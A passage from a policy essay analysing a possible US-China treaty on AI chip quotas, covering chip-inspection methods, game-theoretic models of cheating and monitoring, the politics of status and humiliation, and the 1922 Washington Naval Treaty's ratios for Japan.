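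Under parity at 14.5 million each, an error of 660,000 would be less than 5% of China's quota. The smaller a country's quota, the more precisely inspectors have to count its chips. A frozen ratio would therefore require closer inspection of China than of the United States, and China also has more reason to value secrecy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that growing compute shortens the time available to respond to a discovered breakout, so an undetected stock of chips would become more dangerous over time.

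### Which inspection methods are ready

Governments could start counting chips with existing methods, but they could not yet measure remotely what the chips do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce export controls. It rates on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive and costly. It also gives a high rating to a newer method that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. This method reveals little about the site, but it doesn't cover chips in transit or in a warehouse. The paper gives checks of shipping documents a low rating. CSET is more cautious about tracking by signal. It finds the cost manageable but says the method has "significant shortcomings" and needs physical inspections to follow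 up leads.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, nobody has built a working prototype of a meter inside the chip that could report how much computing the chip had done without revealing the content. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would be another four years before enough chips had one.

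| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | How many chips a declared site holds | Usable now |
| Satellite images, power use and sales records | Whether large undeclared sites exist | Usable now, but weak for small sites |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | About a year away |
| Software that recognises AI training | Whether a data centre is training a model | Works with cooperative operators, unproven against deception |
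| Meters inside chips | How much computing a chip has done | Years of research needed |

Most of these ratings assume that the inspected party is a company, and a government determined to deceive would be harder to guard against. Ansari argues that treaty equipment only has to show traces of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than make tampering impossible.

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in 2024. Most of the methods they examined needed years of research, but physical access could often replace the missing technology. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. This would make a quota verifiable sooner, but the trade-off makes such intrusion hard to accept. Better technology would help mainly by reducing how much inspectors learn about the site.

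Hidden stocks of existing chips are the hardest to count. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could track new chips reliably, because so few companies make advanced chips and the memory they need. Among existing chips, public records let Epoch AI trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to named companies, but it had identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Intelligence agencies could certainly do better, but a treaty would probably still begin with a large uncertainty about old chips. That uncertainty would shrink as the chips wore out and tracked ones replaced them.

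### Whether AI has an equivalent of naval tonnage

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, argues that the US and Chinese governments should talk about AI but sign no agreements. It says that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain", because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, and nobody can tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules. It also notes that the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history despite the Biological Weapons Convention.

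The objection is right about AI models but weaker against a compute quota, which would limit chips instead of parameters. H100-equivalents are a crude unit, but so was tonnage, which didn't measure how well a ship's crew could shoot. The naval treaties had to limit the size of guns as well. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage either, but the Admiralty thought these too small to matter. The biological weapons example shows the danger of a ban without inspections, but a compute treaty could include inspections.

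The stronger part of the objection is that chips are much easier to hide than battleships. A navy could see a rival's new battleship years before it was ready, whereas a truck can move a valuable stock of chips overnight. Like shipyards, chip factories and large data centres are harder to hide, so negotiators could rely on them for most of the count, but not for the smuggled chips already in China.

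Tonnage also measured something a navy could not do without, while AI can improve without more chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers used less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. No known method could find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips. But a country could still make progress that a chip count would miss. The two governments could also restrict research. Scher lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including interviews with researchers and automated review of a company's code, and these would expose far more than counting chips would.

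## How the ratio affects the temptation to cheat

Equal compute would probably give China less reason to cheat on an agreement, but it would also make Chinese cheating harder to respond to. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model in November 2026 that can be used to estimate both effects. Its values for each country's interests are invented, so it is better for showing how the effects work than how large they are.

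### A pause that either side can break

In the model, a leader and a follower agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. Their stocks of chips keep growing. Either may attempt a breakout, a secret violation meant to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. The follower starts six months behind and at first makes 81% of its progress by copying the leader. It has less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped. If the follower cheats, the leader's response window, the time it has to find out and respond, is those 12 months minus the time it takes to restart its own programme.

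In Gan's model, Y is what a country gains from surviving, Z is the extra value of having full strategic control, and χ is the share of that control it would win in an open race. A catastrophe destroys both Y and Z, and its probability is p₀ if both countries pause, p₁ if one advances and p₂ if both do. Developing AI costs c, and pausing costs d.

| Outcome for a country | Formula | Baseline value |
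|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not answer (T) | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances (S) | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.6 |

The baseline sets Y to 1, Z to 4 and χ to one half. The three probabilities of catastrophe are 10%, 20% and 40%, and the costs are 0.8 for developing and 0.2 for pausing. Both countries prefer a shared pause to a race, but without inspection each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

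In Proposition 4, Gan works out how much monitoring would deter cheating and how much the two countries would pay for. Suppose inspectors discover a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they miss it for a whole window of w months is e^(−mw). If they miss it, the cheat gets T. If they find it in time, the rival restarts and both countries get R. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good as cheating if

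m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

Each country also pays η for every unit of m, and it will not pay more than it gains from the pause:

m ≤ (C − R) / η

An agreement can hold only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions for both countries. In the baseline, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so a 12-month window requires at least 0.032 findings a month. With η at 27, the countries would accept up to 0.056 findings a month, so rates between these two figures meet both conditions.

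At the minimum level, inspectors would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. That is enough to deter a country that cares about its average result, because cheating, with a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0, averages 2.5, the same as honesty. The victim of a breakout might want much better odds. If it would tolerate at most a 10% chance of a successful breakout, it would need 0.19 findings a month, over three times what either country would pay for.

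### Why the response window shrinks

Gan assumes that chip stocks double every six months, even during the pause, so a follower that cheats later has more chips to cheat with. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. A shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring, and at 6.89 months the monitoring costs as much as the pause is worth. The catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause, after which the countries would no longer pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

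This date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. The agreement could last through month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could never start if it cost twice as much. Gan also finds that requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5, because the pause would be safer and worth more to both. That is still well short of the five-year pause in Plan A.

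A compute quota could change this result, because Gan's pause restricts research but not chips. If quotas held both sides' compute constant, a follower that cheated in the third year would have no more compute than one that cheated in the first, and the window would stop shrinking. Quotas that rise every year, like Plan A's, would at best slow the shrinking.

### Equal compute leaves less time to respond

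The follower in the baseline is much weaker than China. Its own research proceeds as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute, a ratio of about 60:1, and the rest of its progress comes from copying. Gan also considers a follower that has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing but is still six months behind. This follower catches up in 4.4 months, compared with 12 in the baseline, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That is 0.086 findings a month, well above the 0.056 the countries would pay for, so the agreement could not start at the baseline monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost.

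A follower with plenty of chips catches up faster because its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, whereas copying does. A larger lead in model quality would offset this speed. For an agreement to start at the baseline cost, the follower would have to be at least 11.6 months behind with equal compute, 7.3 months with half the leader's compute, and 4.9 months with a quarter. China's average lag of about seven months would be enough at 4:1 but not at parity.

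If the two countries also had equally good models, a country that cheated would be ahead from the first day. Whether the other side could still respond would then depend on how long a lead must be to be decisive. Gan finds that no agreement is possible at the baseline cost if a six-month lead is enough, but that an agreement could last until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months.

### A small share gives the follower more reason to cheat

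The analysis so far assumes that each country expects half of the strategic control from a race, but a country that is behind would probably expect less. Gan assumes that a pause preserves these shares, so a country that expects little from a race also gets little from the agreement, while an unanswered breakout would still give it all of the strategic control.

With the leader's share at 55%, the last date at which the agreement can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60% it moves to month 2.9. The same formulas can be applied to a follower that expects only 35%, a case Gan does not report. The table assumes a 12-month window:

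| Follower's expected share of control | Findings a month needed to deter it | Findings a month it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 40% | 0.047 | 0.051 |
| 35% | 0.055 | 0.049 |

With a 35% share, the follower values the pause at 1.96 instead of 2.5, but a successful breakout is still worth 3.2 to it. Deterring it therefore takes closer monitoring, while the monitoring it would accept decreases, so there is no agreement. The follower needs a share of about 38% for an agreement to be possible. The leader, which expects the other 65%, is hardly tempted to cheat, and monitoring that produces 0.008 findings a month would deter it.

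At ratios below one third, the follower would do better to stay paused than to join a race, even after discovering that the leader had cheated. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and the leader could break the agreement without fearing a response.

A country's share of control need not match its share of compute. China has about a tenth of America's compute, but it might expect much more than a tenth of the control because it has nuclear weapons and a large manufacturing industry. It might also expect less, if a small lead in AI were enough to take all the control. Nobody has measured how a country's share of control depends on its share of compute.

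The next table shows what share the follower would have to expect at each compute ratio for an agreement to start. It combines Gan's formula for catch-up time with the two conditions on monitoring. It assumes that the follower is six months behind and copies nothing, and that the leader's window stays at 12 months. These calculations are new, and they use all of the model's invented values.

| US-China compute ratio | Months the follower needs to catch up | Share of control it must expect, at the baseline monitoring cost | Share it must expect, at half that cost |
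|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 (frozen) | 11.3 | 40% | Just over 33% |
| 4:1 | 8.0 | 47% | Just over 33% |
| 1.75:1 (Plan A) | 5.7 | 54% | 40% |
| 1:1 (parity) | 4.4 | 58% | 45% |

At the baseline cost of monitoring, neither a frozen ratio nor parity looks promising. A follower with a tenth of its rival's chips is unlikely to expect 40% of the control, and one with equal chips but weaker models is unlikely to expect 58%. Cheaper monitoring helps parity more. A follower with equal chips could then plausibly expect 45% of the control, but one with a tenth of the chips might still not expect a third. A more equal ratio is therefore probably easier to sustain if monitoring is cheap and fast, but if it is expensive, the shorter time to respond to cheating may outweigh the follower's greater satisfaction with the deal.

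### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and the results depend heavily on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. The baseline assumes a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, but the scenario from which the model takes its timing puts the chance at 80%. At 80%, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breakout. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. If the risk were 28%, the pause would be worth so little that the agreement would last three days.

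The 12 months a follower has to answer a breakout by the leader are also an assumption, whereas Gan calculates how long a follower needs to overtake the leader. If the leader's growing chip stock shortened that 12-month window too, and a breakout became decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the last date would move from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

A follower's breakout might also matter less than the model assumes. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36-month pause. The follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts with far more compute and still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. The temporary lead therefore helps the follower only if the follower can use it before then, for instance to coerce its rival.

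The model's cost of monitoring includes money and effort but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. If China feared inspection more than the United States did, it would pay for less monitoring than the tables show, and this would hurt a frozen ratio most. The model also assumes that governments can buy as much monitoring as they want. Until the newer methods that Scher and Thiergart describe are ready, more monitoring would mostly mean more visits to data centres.

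### What other models add

Several other recent models ask whether fear of a catastrophe could remove the temptation to cheat. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two identical countries developing AI that can do most human cognitive work. Let A be the value of getting there first, B the value of getting there second, and x the chance that a cautious country beats one that rushes. Rushing against a cautious rival then brings an expected gain of

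(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If rushing also harms both countries, restraint is stable only when that harm is larger than the gain. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 25%, the shared harm has to exceed 2. Even then, each country will rush if it expects the other to, so Abraham and colleagues think both need a way to verify restraint. They leave the case of unequal countries to later work.

Katzke and Futerman assume a much greater danger than Gan does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, while a state that cheats alone gets only 2, so inspections would serve mainly to reassure. In Gan's baseline, a state does gain by cheating alone, because the chance of catastrophe is only 20%. If that chance were above 34%, a breakout would be worth less than the pause even if nobody responded. The two models therefore differ mostly in how dangerous a lone AI project would be. Danger likewise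 affects the result in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), where the United States and China sabotage each other and conditions for cooperation appear only once the model includes accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes that fear of catastrophe would help. If a rival's AI could destroy a country as surely as its own could, waiting offers no protection, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect when the country deploys. This argument applies to a race already under way in which the loser gets almost nothing. A verified pause would halt the race, but Tan expects verification to become unstable near the end, when one side could break out and win. Tan proposes sharing the winner's gains, which fits the calculation above, in which a follower that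 expects a larger share has less reason to cheat.

Only two of these other models deal directly with unequal countries, and they reach opposite conclusions about which side is more tempted to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced. In the winner-takes-all case with little technical uncertainty, two equal countries will each keep to a mutual pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning, it will keep to the pause however mild the catastrophe, but the laggard will do so only if the catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Racing multiplies the laggard's small chance of winning, and adds to the risk of catastrophe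 only if the laggard wins. This agrees with the effect of unequal shares in Gan's model. But each country in Roussel and colleagues' model chooses only once, so the model cannot show how parity shortens the time to respond.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, find that the leader is the more reluctant party. They set the value of an agreement at 1 and assume that a country stays in it as long as

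(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance of winning) < 1

If an equal deal is worth 1 to a country, winning is worth 1.5, and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the country will cheat only if doing so gives it at least a 74% chance of winning. The same threshold determines whether it will join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still sign, but with these values it would refuse, because racing is worth 1.08 to it. It would sign if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17%, or if the follower offered it terms worth at least 8% more than an equal deal.

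The two analyses disagree because they assume different agreements. Gan's pause would keep each country's existing share of control, much as a frozen ratio would keep its share of compute, so the follower has the most to gain by breaking the pause. Aarne and Petrie assume an equal deal, closer to parity, under which the leader gives up the most by signing. A quota somewhat larger than the follower's could win the leader over, provided the follower still expected enough from the agreement to keep it.

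## Status and humiliation in accepting a lower limit

A country that would gain from a compute agreement might still refuse to sign it, because signing would mark it as the lesser power. A state's status is the rank other states grant it and the privileges they let it claim, and it is separate from security and wealth. China was one of the poorest countries in the world when it took its permanent seat on the UN Security Council in 1971, yet the seat gave it a rank that Japan and West Germany, both far richer, did not have.

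### What a signature adds to an existing gap

By signing an agreement to freeze the ratio, Beijing would publicly accept that the United States is entitled to ten times as much compute as China, and any other government could quote the agreement back to it. This would be true even if it took years for the limit to hold back Chinese factories. Estimates of the gap are already public, but they don't restrict how much compute China may have, as a quota would.

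In the earlier worked example, the lowest share of compute that Beijing would accept was eC − sC, its expected share without a deal minus its savings from one. If signing as the lesser power also costs Beijing h in lost status, measured in the same units, its lowest acceptable share rises to

eC − sC + h

With savings of 15 points on each side, the two governments could agree on any Chinese share from 15% to 20%. If h is 6 points, Beijing needs at least 21% and no deal is possible. If better presentation cuts h to 2 points, they could agree on any share from 17% to 20%, even though neither side has offered the other more chips. These numbers are invented, like the others in that example.

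Humiliation may also make people care less about what they would lose if a deal failed, which would lower sC. *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences* (Masterson 2022) tested both effects in survey and laboratory experiments. Masterson made participants feel humiliated and then asked them to make an unrelated decision, so that any change would come from the feeling itself rather than from news about a foreign threat. The results supported the idea that humiliation shrinks the range of deals people will accept.

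### Theories of rank and conflict

Political scientists disagree about whether states pursue status out of anger or calculation. Jonathan Renshon's book *Fighting for Status* (2017) argues that they do so out of calculation. Renshon defines status dissatisfaction as the gap between the status a state receives and the status it believes it deserves. Using experiments, network analysis and historical cases, he finds that states with larger gaps start more military disputes and wars, and that winning raises their status. They also care more about their rank among their peers than about their rank in the world. Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019) discuss these findings in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*.

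Renshon also ran an experiment on senior political and military officials, who played a decision game for real money. Those who feared losing status were more likely to keep paying into a failing course of action, though feeling powerful protected them against this.

Joslyn Barnhart's *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020) gives more weight to emotion. It argues that states humiliated by an international event become more aggressive and more eager for advanced weapons and other symbols of recovery, sometimes for decades. In this account, humiliation is the response to a loss of status that people think they did not deserve. A government can suffer it when it fails at something a state of its rank should manage, such as beating a weaker army, or when others deny it privileges its rank should bring. A 10:1 quota would humiliate China in the second way, and the higher its leaders think China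 should rank, the worse the humiliation would be.

Barnhart's evidence comes from survey experiments, statistics and case studies. In one experiment, Americans who read one of four short accounts of threats to their country's status were more willing to support aggressive policies than a control group that read nothing. In the statistical study, states that had lost a war were 42% more likely to start a conflict in the following ten years than states that had not. "Conflict" includes threats and displays of force as well as war.

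That figure is weak evidence about a quota signed in peacetime. Masterson's review in *Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022) notes that defeat also changes a country's economy, population and domestic politics, any of which might lead to later conflicts. Barnhart's account of responses short of war is more useful here. In it, a humiliated government may withdraw for a time, protest, or acquire status symbols. A treaty that capped China's chips but not its robots, satellites or warheads would give Beijing an extra reason to build those.

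*The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review of four books, describes Steven Ward's claim that status best explains why rising powers try to overturn the international order. Such a power may tolerate a low rank while its leaders expect to rise, but if they conclude that others will never allow it, the advocates of patience lose the argument at home. By this reasoning, a permanently frozen ratio is the worst design, because Chinese officials would know that the gap will never close. A 10:1 ratio that narrows to 4:1 over ten years would be easier to defend.

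Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko are more hopeful. They studied how China and Russia responded to American primacy after the Cold War, using research on low-ranking social groups. Such groups can imitate their superiors to gain admission, compete with them directly, or seek distinction in another area. Larson and Shevchenko argue that both countries often chose the third option. Beijing, for example, presented itself as a responsible power that was rising peacefully. They also argue that Washington could win more cooperation by recognising the two countries' standing. They similarly interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy as an attempt to make the Soviet Union great through moral leadership. Under the 1987 missile treaty, Moscow destroyed more than twice as many missiles as Washington, but both sides ended at zero and Gorbachev won admiration abroad. A country can therefore make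 larger cuts than its rival without losing rank if the final limits are equal.

### The century of humiliation

Chinese schools teach that foreign powers humiliated a great civilisation for about a hundred years, from the start of the First Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949. Treaties are central to this history. After losing to Britain, China ceded Hong Kong and opened five ports in 1842. Later agreements exempted foreigners from Chinese courts and held China's import tariffs to around 5%. The Chinese call these the "unequal treaties" because China was forced to sign them and got little in return.

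The Boxer Protocol of 1901, which foreign powers dictated after occupying Beijing, barred China for two years from importing weapons or the materials to make them. It also required China to demolish the forts that guarded the route from the sea to the capital. A Chinese critic could easily compare a compute quota to this protocol, especially if American export controls on chipmaking equipment stayed in place.

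The slogan "never forget national humiliation" became popular in China only in 1915, more than 70 years after the Opium War. The Chinese Communist Party revived the theme in the early 1990s with a Patriotic Education Campaign in schools, museums and the news media. *National Humiliation and International Conflict* (Masterson, 2020) studies stories of national humiliation in China and India. It argues that political groups spread these stories when they can blame a rival and escape blame themselves, and that events alone do not produce them. A party that had signed an unequal compute quota could hardly campaign against it, but a rival faction could. Masterson adds that leaders must feel the humiliation themselves to tell the story well, so for Chinese officials it may be more than a tactic.

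Chinese officials have invoked dignity in negotiations. When trade talks with Washington broke down in May 2019, Vice-Premier Liu He told reporters that every country has its dignity, so the text of the agreement had to be balanced. He listed this as a separate demand from the removal of tariffs and the amount of American goods China would buy.

People can see a dispute as a continuation of China's century of humiliation without wanting to fight over it. In March 2013, six months after anti-Japanese protests in more than 100 cities, researchers interviewed over 1,400 people in five Chinese cities about the islands that China and Japan both claim. The University of Western Australia reported that respondents were cautious about military action and open in principle to compromise. According to The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014), younger people were slightly more likely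 than their elders to connect the dispute to the century of humiliation, but less likely to favour sending in the military.

### How Chinese citizens judge leaders who back down

Several experiments have tested whether Chinese citizens punish concessions. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, repeated an American experiment on 3,261 Chinese adults. Participants read that one country had invaded another. In some versions China stayed out, and in others it threatened to intervene or sent forces and then backed down. The table shows how many percentage points more people disapproved of backing down than of staying out:

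| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval, China | Rise in disapproval, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force with casualties | 13 | 32 |

Chinese participants objected to backing down, but less than Americans did. Li and Chen then asked another 2,114 people about a UN peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 8.7 points higher when China broke a promise to take part than when it had never made one. Of the 256 people who explained why they disapproved of the broken promise, 62% mentioned China's international reputation.

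These people punished a gap between words and deeds. Beijing has not publicly demanded an equal quota, so it could still accept less without breaking its word. If Xi promised parity, a smaller quota would become harder to justify.

Public approval of a concession also depends on how the government presents it. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) tested five ways of presenting a concession in a territorial dispute, in a 2015 survey experiment in China. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the cost of conflict to China's development, or accepted UN mediation. It fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists, when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats. Beijing would therefore probably find it easier to defend a compute quota to its public if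 the quota came out of UN talks than if it followed an American ultimatum.

Economic pressure may work differently from military threats. In *Harnessing the Masses*, Yue (2021) surveyed 2,110 Chinese internet users in August 2018 and 1,398 in January 2019, during the trade war with the United States. Participants judged outcomes in which China either gave way or stood firm and faced tariffs. They valued the reputation for resolve that came from standing firm, but disliked the economic losses. In August, the losses weighed at most a fifth as much as reputation in their judgments. By January, after the tariffs had come into force, the losses weighed about half as much, and among people with milder views of the United States the two counted almost equally.

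Of these studies, Yue's is the closest to a dispute over chips, and it suggests that economic losses can outweigh wounded pride. However, the respondents in Yue's and Li and Chen's online surveys were younger, richer or more urban than China's population as a whole. Tariffs also affect households more visibly than a shortage of AI chips would, so economic losses might count for less in a dispute over compute.

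### How far Beijing can manage opinion

The Chinese government can also influence what the public hears and does. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Weiss (2013) argues that Beijing chooses whether to allow nationalist protests, and that foreign governments can learn from the choice because both tolerating and repressing protests carry risks. Beijing allowed anti-American demonstrations in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, it prevented demonstrations and settled the dispute within weeks.

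A government can also use strong words in place of strong action. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two experiments in which Chinese citizens disapproved of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague threats that the government did not act on. Beijing could presumably denounce American hegemony and sign an unequal quota soon afterwards, as long as it had not named a ratio it would never accept.

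Beijing therefore seems able to loosen the constraint of public opinion, at least before it has committed itself. That weakens a Chinese negotiator's claim that the people would never accept a smaller quota. Foreigners may not believe the claim anyway. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* compared 11 countries and found that Singaporeans took Chinese popular nationalism most seriously as a sign of Beijing's resolve, while Australians were the most sceptical. The feelings of Xi and other senior officials about rank are probably the harder constraint, but no survey has measured them.

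### When equality is the insult

France's experience in 1922 shows that a country can also feel demoted by an equal limit. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The French had asked for 350,000 tons, slightly more than Japan received. They considered Italy's claim to parity baseless and accepted it only under British and American pressure. They also refused matching limits on cruisers and submarines. Italy's government celebrated a great success, although its fleet never equalled France's.

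American officials might react to parity in compute as the French did. Someone who believes, as Bessent does, that China is far behind would see equal quotas as a loss of rank, even if the United States kept all its chips. After the 1972 SALT I agreements with Moscow, some American officials and members of Congress became preoccupied with matching or exceeding Soviet numbers, as Larson recounts in Rathbun and colleagues' roundtable. Although the United States could already destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation, they feared it would lose influence if it looked inferior.

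A leading power may also refuse to recognise a rival's status for reasons other than pride. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* gives three possible reasons: the leading power's anxiety about its own position, a conflict with its other interests, and fear that recognition would undermine the ideas on which the international or domestic order rests. The paper uses these to explain why the United States denied Japan equal status before the Second World War. An American politician might similarly fear that parity in AI would put an authoritarian system on the same moral level as a democracy.

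Third countries create a similar problem for China. If states care most about their rank among their peers, as Renshon finds, a quota for India equal to China's might offend Beijing more than the American lead would. Negotiators would have to consider this when setting quotas for the rest of the world.

### Whether status is a cover for material interests

Governments may appeal to honour when they want weapons or money, and France had a security reason to object to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which gave it and Italy equal battleship tonnage. France had to defend its Atlantic and Mediterranean coasts and a large overseas empire, while Italy could keep its whole fleet in the Mediterranean, so equal tonnage could leave France weaker there. But the treaty let France start replacing its old battleships in 1927, and it did not begin a new one until 1932. Although money was short after the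 war, a government worried mainly about battleships would probably have used its allowance sooner. Security better explains France's refusal to limit submarines, which were cheaper and which it intended to build.

Leaders' own words rarely show whether they were more concerned with status or power. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would "have to take second place among the Powers". Renshon reads this as mostly about status. Levy, in the 2019 roundtable, thinks Russian leaders feared a shift in the balance of power and the loss of influence in the Balkans. In his report to the tsar the next day, Sazonov dwelt on the balance of power and hardly mentioned honour.

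The wider historical record is also disputed. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, classified the motives for wars since 1648 and concluded that leading and rising powers fought for standing far more often than for security or material gain. Any such classification depends on judgements like the one about Sazonov. Levy also points to Germany, which gave up a contest for status when it became too expensive. In 1911 and 1912 it abandoned its naval race with Britain and moved the money to its army.

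Better evidence would come from making a government choose between rank and resources. For example, American negotiators could offer Beijing either 30 units of compute under a published 3:1 ratio or 25 units under a rule that applied equally to everyone. A government that cared only about capability would take the 30. Negotiators could also offer the same quota with and without publishing it, since a purely material objection should not depend on whether the quota is public. A demand for an allowance that China could not fill for many years would also point to status, as Italy's did, although an unused allowance could become valuable later. Nobody has reported such an offer, so the value of h for Beijing is unknown.

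### Making an unequal limit less insulting

The simplest remedy is a rule that gives both countries the same terms but leaves their holdings unequal. The cap on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose would do this, as would quotas based on economic output. Equal quotas set well above China's present stock would go further, because China would have the same quota as the United States but could not fill it until its factories caught up. Italy gladly accepted such an arrangement with France in 1922. The United States would take a bigger risk than France did, however, because China would be far more likely than Italy to build up to its limit.

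Governments could also avoid putting both numbers in one document. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi announced climate targets side by side, each presented as a national decision. The United States promised to cut its emissions by 26–28% from their 2005 level by 2025, and China promised that its emissions would peak around 2030. China's target was looser, so the precedent shows that Beijing can accept different obligations in a joint announcement, but not that it would accept the stricter ones. Germany went further in 1913, when its naval minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, told a parliamentary committee that ten German battleships to Britain's sixteen would be acceptable. Germany could say this without signing an agreement, but that also left it free to change its position.

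Secret quotas would be harder to sustain. The US Senate would have to see the figures before it approved a treaty, inspectors would need them, and outside researchers could estimate them from chip sales and satellite images. A leak would reveal both the inequality and the attempt to hide it. Li and Chen's results suggest that the Chinese public would punish the government for the deception if the leaked quotas contradicted what it had said.

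A prominent role in running the agreement would give China another kind of status. The inspection agency could have its headquarters in Shanghai, where Beijing already wants to host a world AI organisation, with American and Chinese co-chairs and equal numbers of inspectors. Barnhart argues that great powers expect others to consult them on global questions, and having a co-chair would meet that expectation daily. The United States would give up no chips under this arrangement, but Beijing would gain real influence over inspections. American politicians who see AI as a contest between political systems might find that harder to accept than a few more Chinese data centres.

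## Japan and the naval ratios, 1921 to 1936

Japan is the clearest historical case of a proud, rising power accepting a smaller quota than its rivals. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed it 315,000 tons of capital ships, 60% of the British or American limit, although the Japanese navy had insisted on 70%. Japan accepted the lower figure for over a decade, but in 1934 its government rejected ratios altogether.

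### Why the navy wanted 70%

Japanese and American naval officers were planning for the same war. Japan would capture the Philippines, which the United States then held, and the American battle fleet would cross the Pacific to take them back. The Japanese fleet would meet the American fleet in the western Pacific and try to destroy it in a single battle, as Japan had destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905.

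The historian Sadao Asada describes Japan's naval planning in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's (1994) *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*. In 1920 Tokyo obtained a copy of a secret American war plan. From intelligence like this, the Naval General Staff, which planned Japan's operations, concluded that the American fleet would need to be at least one and a half times as large as Japan's to win.

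By that rule, Japan needed at least two-thirds of American tonnage. With 70%, it would face a fleet 1.43 times as large as its own, not quite enough to beat it. With 60%, the American fleet would be 1.67 times as large, more than enough. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, who became the treaty's fiercest opponent, thought the Americans pressed for 60% and the Japanese for 70% because both navies had made the same calculation.

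Kato Kanji also argued that the poorer country needed more ships in peacetime, because the United States could turn its factories to shipbuilding once a war began, while Japan would have to win early with the ships it had. He believed that Japan had a right to full equality as a sovereign state, so a 70% ratio was already a concession.

### A race Japan expected to lose

In 1920 the Diet, Japan's parliament, approved an "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Naval construction was taking up to a third of the national budget, according to *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985). The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo (no relation to Kato Kanji), had designed the programme, but he had admitted to a Diet committee in February 1919 that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it".

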